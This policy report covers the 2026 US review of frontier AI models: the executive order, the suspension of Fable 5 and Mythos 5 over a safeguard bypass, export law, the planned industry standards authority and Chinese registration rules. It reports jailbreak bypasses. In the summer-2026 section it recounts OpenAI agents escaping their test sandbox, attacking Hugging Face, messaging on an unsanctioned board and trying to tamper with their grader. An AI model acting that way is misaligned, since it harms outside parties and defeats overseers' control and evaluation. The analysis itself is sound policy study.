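- ask the government whether a model it is developing meets that definition;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners;
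- work with the government to choose the partners who will have early access.

Biden's 2023 order set a public threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a company could tell from its training plan whether it had to report, whereas under Trump's order it has to ask. The new test is closer to officials' concerns because it measures what a model can do instead of how much compute was used to train it. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so being unusually good at helping someone design a pathogen would not bring a model under the test.

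If a developer planned to give a covered model to its first outside partners on 1 October, government testers could have it from 1 September. Officials would help choose the partners, which might include power companies and rural hospitals. The order does not set a length for the partner stage or a date for public release, and it has no step at which the government approves or rejects the model.

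An earlier draft from May, which the White House abandoned, allowed 90 days. Under that draft, the developer in the example would have handed over its model in early July. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered the public a model of the same class 63 days later, so a 90-day review could have used up a developer's whole lead over its rivals. The shorter period is easier for companies to accept, but it gives the testers a third of the time.

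The end of Section 3 bars reading that section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to Section 3. Another part of the order preserves the powers that Congress has already given to each department, including Commerce's power to require export licences. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge the NSA's decision about a model.

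On 8 June, Heath objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers comments. Companies did have a say in private. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions ten weeks of close work with officials on the approach behind the order. That work would have started in late April, about two weeks after the company announced Mythos Preview.

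### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff.

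The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Commerce also threatened criminal charges. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

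The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believes officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found it. The worry was that attackers who got past the safeguards could use the model's hacking skills.

The government and Anthropic describe the hours before the letter differently. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous White House official described the controls to Politico as "a last resort", used only after officials had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Both accounts could be true if officials were pressing the company to act on a finding they had not yet documented for it.

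Anthropic complied but argued that the finding did not justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. It distinguished between a narrow bypass, which gets a model to do one thing it should refuse, and a universal bypass, which gives access to a wide range of dangerous abilities. It said Amazon's finding was narrow and that nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5. It warned that if governments recalled models over narrow bypasses, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely, because no company can yet prevent such bypasses.

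Anthropic later ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a product to defend, so the results warrant some caution. But Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that more than 100 outside cybersecurity researchers also publicly objected to the ban because it was hampering defensive work.

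The best argument for the government is that on 12 June it could not know how broadly the bypass worked. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic expected someone would eventually find a universal bypass. A short suspension while experts checked would have been a reasonable precaution.

This argument doesn't explain why the suspension included Mythos 5. Anthropic had given that model fewer safeguards and offered it only to vetted defenders, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed little new about Mythos 5. The government may have had other reasons to worry about foreign access to the model, but it did not publish any.

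The decision also involved few people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Under the executive order, the NSA, the Treasury and several others would have judged models together, with Commerce in a consulting role. Commerce was able to act alone ten days after the order because it controlled export licences.

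### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company confidentially that it needs a licence for something others may still export freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that could end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

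The second ground fits the order badly. The regulation concerns particular countries and uses, but the letter covered every foreign national, including a Canadian accountant or a hospital in Denmark. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis.

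It is not even clear that Anthropic was exporting anything. The rules cover sending an item abroad and also "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person. For example, an engineer who shows a controlled chip design to a foreign colleague in California may need a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or code. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers.

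BIS's past positions support that view. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export, provided that the access did not transfer technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it said that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Members of Congress have also proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that they think it lacks this power now.

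Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends an existing model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay in the Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak because existing rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

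The government had a stronger case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights, because the weights probably count as technology. Its case regarding ordinary customers looks doubtful. An exception for widely published software might also have helped Anthropic.

Anthropic obeyed the order, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which uses Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, challenged it in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before any court had decided whether the order was lawful. Lifting them may have left the court with little reason to rule. The government therefore kept an effective power without having to defend its legality to a judgment.

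### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter, and for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The approved organisations were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter and notes that Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off.

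Anthropic changed its safeguards during those weeks by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic summarized CAISI's view fairly, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the suspension.

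The 30 June letter cites several promises by Anthropic as the basis for lifting the controls. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The last promise is the most important. To get back the two models Commerce had suspended, the company made a commitment about models it had not yet built.

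By its own account, Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work alongside the government's evaluators and to supply "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The suspension didn't produce all of these commitments, since some continued work the company had done with the government for almost two years.

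The offer of compute would ease a shortage for public testers, but it would also make them depend partly on the company they are examining. Although the company could hardly refuse to run one embarrassing test, it could give the testers less compute next time.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It would consider four things:

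- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily others can find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. A scale like this could have helped both sides in June, because officials had no agreed threshold for intervening. But under the draft, developers would rate the failures of their own products, and the government had not agreed to act only when the score was high.

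### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shown the government the models and its plans for them. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who those partners were, although the framework for such requests did not exist yet.

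Secondary accounts describe a stronger role for the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer. The Stack, also citing Bloomberg, puts the number of partners at 20. OpenAI says it had "shared" the partners' participation, which could mean anything from sending a list to waiting for approval. If officials did approve each customer, they had more control over this launch than the executive order describes, since the order provides for choosing partners together.

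OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the delay as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. The limited stage lasted about two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

The government's request was probably not the only reason for the slow start. OpenAI assessed Sol as below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but said it could not anticipate every use of the model in its tests, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It had already restricted a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. OpenAI might therefore have chosen a limited preview even without the request, though it probably would not have kept an entire model family from paying customers.

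### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished roughly on time. On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official did not describe its contents. The White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

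The text of the review framework remained secret through the autumn, although a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the government in September to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the large companies had read the rules, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out of the preview. Companies that know the rules can schedule time for a review before release, but a small developer without that knowledge may not learn that its model is covered until an official calls.

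The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether companies that follow it may share their models with other governments.

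The UK's AI Security Institute published some of the best independent evidence about Mythos Preview and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. If the framework gave US agencies exclusive early access, the public would lose this source of test results, which doesn't depend on the US government.

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a review secret. A published cyber benchmark could show attackers what government experts consider possible. Developers could also train a model to score just below a known threshold, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the published limit for chips.

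De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but thinks the government can protect its tests without hiding the whole process. Export rules have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests a public screen based on compute or capabilities that would tell developers when to expect a review, while the government keeps the tests secret. A developer could still try to stay below the screen's threshold, but it would know less about the tests themselves. This seems a better balance than a threshold that nobody outside the process can check. It would also let small developers find out whether to expect a review without asking the NSA.

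As far as is publicly known, the framework was still unpublished in early December, but the government was plainly receiving information from the companies by then. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that US developers had disclosed AI discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies had assessed the problem with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. CNA reports that the administration's AI task force repeated that assessment the next day, at the meeting that set dates for the companies' internal checks under the September accord. Officials published that timetable while still withholding the framework for the government's own checks.

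### Whether this is licensing

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In an ordinary licensing system, the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it, and the authority can say no. The administration's account is that it has created nothing of the kind, since the executive order is voluntary and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Officials present the June letter as an emergency measure against one company. The four main steps differ a good deal in how much freedom they left:

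| Step | What the government wanted | Could the company refuse? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, from 2024 | Access to models for testing | Yes | Five companies signed |
| Order of 2 June | Up to 30 days' access and a role in choosing partners | Yes, by its text | Agencies completed a secret framework |
| Letter of 12 June | No access for foreigners without a licence | Only by risking prosecution | Anthropic switched off both models |
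| Request about GPT-5.6 | A small first group of users | Legally, yes | OpenAI complied for about two weeks |

The 12 June letter is the only item in the table that was licensing in the ordinary sense, though it covered just two models for 18 days. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the general public within weeks, and OpenAI did not need a licence to launch GPT-5.6.

What happened after the legal requirement ended supports Conner's description. According to the Atlantic Council, the terms of the 30 June letter left Mythos 5 with approved US organisations, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about when its other partners, including those abroad, could have the model back. From 30 June the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a European bank, but it continued to seek the government's agreement.

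The June letter also gave government requests more weight. When officials asked OpenAI for a limited launch, the company had just seen its main rival lose its best models in an evening. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. OpenAI's explanation that the delay was its best route to a wide release fits this view well. The threat of state action, or "shadow of hierarchy", was more immediate here than when a bill is pending, because the department had already shown it could act within hours and without Congress.

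The government still depended on the companies' consent. It needed their models for testing, their staff to explain the safeguards and, increasingly, their compute. It also benefited from their decision not to fight in court. If Anthropic had sued and won, BIS would have lost its claim to control remote access, and the government's next request to OpenAI would have carried much less weight. A company with less to lose might take that risk, but Anthropic was already in litigation with the government, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in March, and it had customers waiting for Fable 5.

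Export powers also threaten some developers more than others. They work well against a company that serves customers worldwide, because it can hardly separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. They would do much less to stop a US developer from publishing a model's weights, if the exception for widely published software applied. The government may therefore be least able to stop the developers it left out of its consultations.

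A law could benefit both the government and developers. As a modest step, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features of the models that concern it, so that every developer knows where the limit is. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to legislate because a new president can easily undo an executive measure. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Under a law like that, companies could no longer refuse a review, and officials would have to show their evidence.

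## The labs' plan for their own standards authority

Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set common rules for testing models, reporting accidents and approving auditors. It is the most far-reaching plan led by firms, although the companies first wanted the government to oversee it.

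### The Frontier Model Forum

The three companies already had an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in July 2023, the month of the first White House pledge. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members exchange information about risks and publish guidance on topics such as safety frameworks. The Forum also helped raise a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, about a tenth of what Anthropic later committed in credits to Project Glasswing.

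The Forum's members documented their safety work better than other companies did, but the Forum has no power to make a member fix a model or delay its release. Members have cooperated most easily where doing so protects every member's business. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) noted reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese developers who copied their models. All three companies lose sales to such copies, so none has much reason to stop cooperating.

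### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 95% of them ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the program that graded them. METR investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the grading worked. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards.

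That month, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The idea of a standards body came from Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. He was reacting partly to the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face cannot have prompted the idea, because he published it on 14 July, six days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

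In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States create the standards authority and that industry pay most of its costs, including the compute for large-scale tests. Scores on a set of benchmarks would decide which models counted as frontier models. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the authority could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

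Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was among those who supported the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a stricter approach, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He argued that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors, so the risks were growing faster than the means of controlling them. A more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack could, he warned, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

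- each lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models;
- labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. The second step could include limits on the compute used in a training run, as Holland & Knight explain, or checkpoints at which a model with a dangerous ability must meet extra safety conditions before development continues. Under such limits, companies would be rationing compute among themselves, which only governments have tried on any scale.

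Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Elon Musk supported Amodei too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow and thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the July attack, which involved a model OpenAI had not released.

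Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That is reasonable as far as customers are concerned, but the July attack harmed an outside organisation that OpenAI had not consulted about the test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the warnings irresponsible and said the idea that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". Nvidia would sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, though this doesn't make him wrong.

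### From federal oversight to a private plan

For a few weeks, the government itself seemed likely to create the body. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his proposal that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. Officials drafted an executive order.

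*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order stalled because it lacked support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese journalist 李, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Both may be right, since *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also advised President Trump against a standards body.

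The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further, 李 reports. This resembles orchestration, in which a government enlists private groups to pursue its goals, but the White House is not known to have offered the companies any money, authority or legal protection. The request also carried little threat of regulation, because Trump had just dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". The companies had their own reasons to continue. They had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

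Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for a report on 24 September, which 李 relays in detail. The new body would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

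The last two would fill gaps in the White House accord, which the companies signed five days after the report. The accord requires outside auditors but doesn't define who qualifies.

The planners had not settled whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, already does some of this work, but some members of the working group doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests. They wanted the authority to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but had not agreed how to divide the work. If both tested the same model and got different results, a developer could cite whichever result it preferred.

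The working group had also discussed who might lead the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. The list suggests that the companies wanted support from both parties. Christiano's board seat would raise a question about his independence from OpenAI, one of the authority's founders.

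The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models it assesses, so these developers could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority's membership terms and means of enforcement were not known.

### What FINRA can do

The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees.

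FINRA is private, but its power comes from the law. A securities firm that deals with the US public generally has to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

| | FINRA | The planned authority, from what is known |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires it of most brokers | Voluntary |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | No government body |
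| Access to records | Can demand documents and testimony from members | Whatever members agree to provide |
| Penalties | Can fine a firm, suspend it or end its business with the public | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Not set out |

If FINRA expels a broker, the law bars it from most of its business. An AI company that left the planned authority could still release its next model the following day. It might lose some cautious customers, and other members might criticise it, but they could not stop the release.

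The companies could create some of these powers by contract. They could agree to open their records to inspectors, for example, and deposit money that they would forfeit if they broke the rules. Such a contract would be much stronger than the White House accord. But it would bind only the companies that signed it, and they could presumably change any terms they found inconvenient.

The SEC's supervision also protects brokers and exchanges from some lawsuits. In 1975 the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions, which would normally be illegal price-fixing, because Congress had put those rates under the SEC's supervision. By giving up federal oversight, the labs lost the best reason to expect similar protection for an agreement to slow down.

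### Where the plan stood in December 2026

The companies had not announced a launch by early December. In September they hoped to open the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. One news aggregator reported a launch in October, but neither the companies nor an established news outlet is known to have confirmed it.

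OpenAI was still looking for agreement on basic limits in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of capability. They would promise not to go beyond a certain level until they could better understand and monitor their models. Altman wrote that he hoped "we can agree as a field to common limits", according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

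Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work day to day in August and became chair of Google DeepMind. *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (The National, 2026) reports that he planned to spend more time on policy. This could help the standards authority he proposed, or it could just leave him with less say over what Google does. The White House accord is voluntary and sets no deadlines, but CNA reported that its signatories agreed with officials on 3 December to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The authority would be a natural body to write those standards if it existed by then.

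### Sharing a test result and agreeing to wait

US competition law limits how far rivals can coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

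Suppose two labs each plan to release a model in March. The first lab discovers in testing that its model can escape a common type of isolated environment. It tells the second lab how the escape worked and how to prevent it, and each lab then decides for itself whether a March release is still safe. This resembles sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which US antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

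Suppose the two labs also agree that neither will release its model before June. Customers who could have chosen between two better products in March must wait three months, and neither lab risks losing them to the other. A court could see this as an agreement to restrict output, even if both labs sincerely feared an accident. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' society, which claimed that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

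In a third arrangement, between these two, the labs could develop and publish a common test for escapes, and each could decide separately not to release a model that fails. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the labs would have been wiser to emphasise common safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. Most of the authority's reported functions fit this approach, but Pachocki's limits fit it badly because developers would be promising one another not to build a better product.

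A European case shows how lawful cooperation can become illegal. Carmakers worked together on technology to clean exhaust gases, then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. AI labs would have a more sympathetic case, because they would be holding back risky capabilities rather than a public benefit, but they would still be agreeing not to compete on quality.

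Lawyers disagree about how a court would treat a slowdown. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run and so helps competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety argument probably won't save an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production, and that existing statutes only partly protect joint research.

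Amodei had acknowledged the problem in his essay and suggested government mediation or a waiver. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave the bid that label. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes three other current or former officials who saw no need for an exemption. One of them, the Justice Department's Stanley Woodward, invited any lab with a concern to discuss it with him.

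The labs can therefore probably share test results and threat information without a new law. Official guidance would make this safer, but would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down. They cite the employees' July statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. The claim looks weak on the known facts, because four executives can publicly support the same essay without agreeing to do anything. But the lawsuit gives the companies' lawyers a good reason to keep any discussion of release dates out of the new authority.

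### Whether the labs are shutting out competitors

Smaller companies worry about who will write the standards. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but says in eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) that the dispute is over "who writes them" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these three larger labs, but it is also the kind of developer that would have to follow their rules.

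In "The Theory of Economic Regulation", the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies his argument to this case. Large companies can spread the cost of auditors and compliance staff over far more customers than small ones can. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. No rule requires anyone to spend $200 million a year on this, but a small company could not spend nearly that much if customers or lawmakers began to expect it.

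Voluntary standards can also become law, and the White House accord suggests that its own steps might. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the labs, argues that the signatories would then be subject to rules they wrote and already met, while open-weight and mid-sized developers would have to build the same structures from nothing. The planned authority could have this effect on a larger scale because its standards would be more detailed.

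Some standards would also be harder for developers of open weights to meet. Suppose the authority requires every developer to correct serious flaws after release. A company that offers its model only through an API can add a safeguard for all users within hours. A start-up that has published the weights of a frontier model can release a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone stop using the old one. It would find a rule requiring developers to monitor how people use their models just as hard to follow. Such standards would require a few days' work from the API company but would prevent the start-up from releasing open weights.

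That makes it important for open-weight developers to help write the rule, which may still be justified because a flaw that nobody can correct is a real danger. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board and would have exempted every model below the frontier. Leaving open developers out of the first round spares them the burden for now, but the main standards may be finished by the time they join.

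The labs reply that no company can safely slow down alone, because its rivals would take its customers and its lead. How well a standards body could solve this problem depends on what each lab would gain by cheating. Take two labs and give each outcome an invented value. Each lab gets 10 if both wait, 5 if both race, and nothing if it waits while the other races. Suppose that racing while the other waits is worth 8. If *p* is the probability that the other lab waits, then waiting is the better choice when:

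10*p* > 8*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 5/7

A lab that is more than about 71% sure that its rival will wait should therefore wait too. In this case, the labs mostly need reassurance, which evaluators working inside both companies could provide. But if racing alone is worth 12, a lab does better by racing even when it is certain that the other will wait. Evaluators could then only report the cheating, and the labs would also need a penalty worth more than 2 to deter it. FINRA has the power to impose that kind of penalty, but the planned authority would not have it.

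The labs' behaviour provides some evidence about which case is closer to reality. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September without waiting for anyone else. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model until January, and its shares rose about 9% that day, according to Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. A company can evidently afford a short delay by itself. But Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk, and a delay that long would cost a company far more than one of a few weeks. The argument for coordination is therefore much stronger for a long slowdown than for the testing and audit rules that the authority is expected to write.

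Some of the critics most worried about AI also distrust the labs' motives. In November the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, led a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation" while racing towards superintelligence. More than 1,000 people signed it, according to the center's *AISN #86*. These critics object that the company is doing too little to reduce the danger, whereas Gomez fears that its rules will hurt his business.

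Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is some evidence against the charge that the labs only want to burden others. He asked for a law under which a new frontier model could not help build a more capable successor for 60 to 90 days. This would mainly restrict the few companies whose models are good enough to do so, including his own. He also wanted government-approved tests that could block a release. Under such a law, rivals would not need an agreement among themselves to slow down, and companies that had stayed out of the authority would also have to comply.

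## China: state registration and open-weight release

US labs began planning their own standards authority after Washington failed to create one. In China, by contrast, a company needs official approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public. But Chinese developers are best known abroad for publishing the weights of their strongest models, a practice that universities and companies seem to have started themselves. So Chatham House, a London think tank, seems only partly right to contrast "China's state-directed AI labs" with the rest of the world, where it says private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI.

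### How a service gets registered

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other departments in 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. A company that only develops a model, or only uses one internally, is outside them. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a registration, and in practice this includes most public chatbots. The process has four steps:

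1. The company tests its training data and its model against a technical standard and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the cyberspace office of its province, with its user terms, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, usually tries out the service, and forwards the application to the CAC in Beijing.
4. The CAC reviews the application and, if satisfied, issues a registration number.

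The Chinese term for this registration, *bei'an*, means filing something for the record. But a company that launches a public chatbot without a registration number risks having to shut it down, so the system works much like licensing. A lighter provincial procedure covers companies that build a service on someone else's registered model through an API.

The standard that regulators published in 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. It sets numerical pass marks:

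| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test has to include questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. The standard's introduction also tells developers to watch for models that could help someone write malicious software or make weapons. It sets no pass mark for this, so a model could do well on every row of the table and still be very good at hacking.

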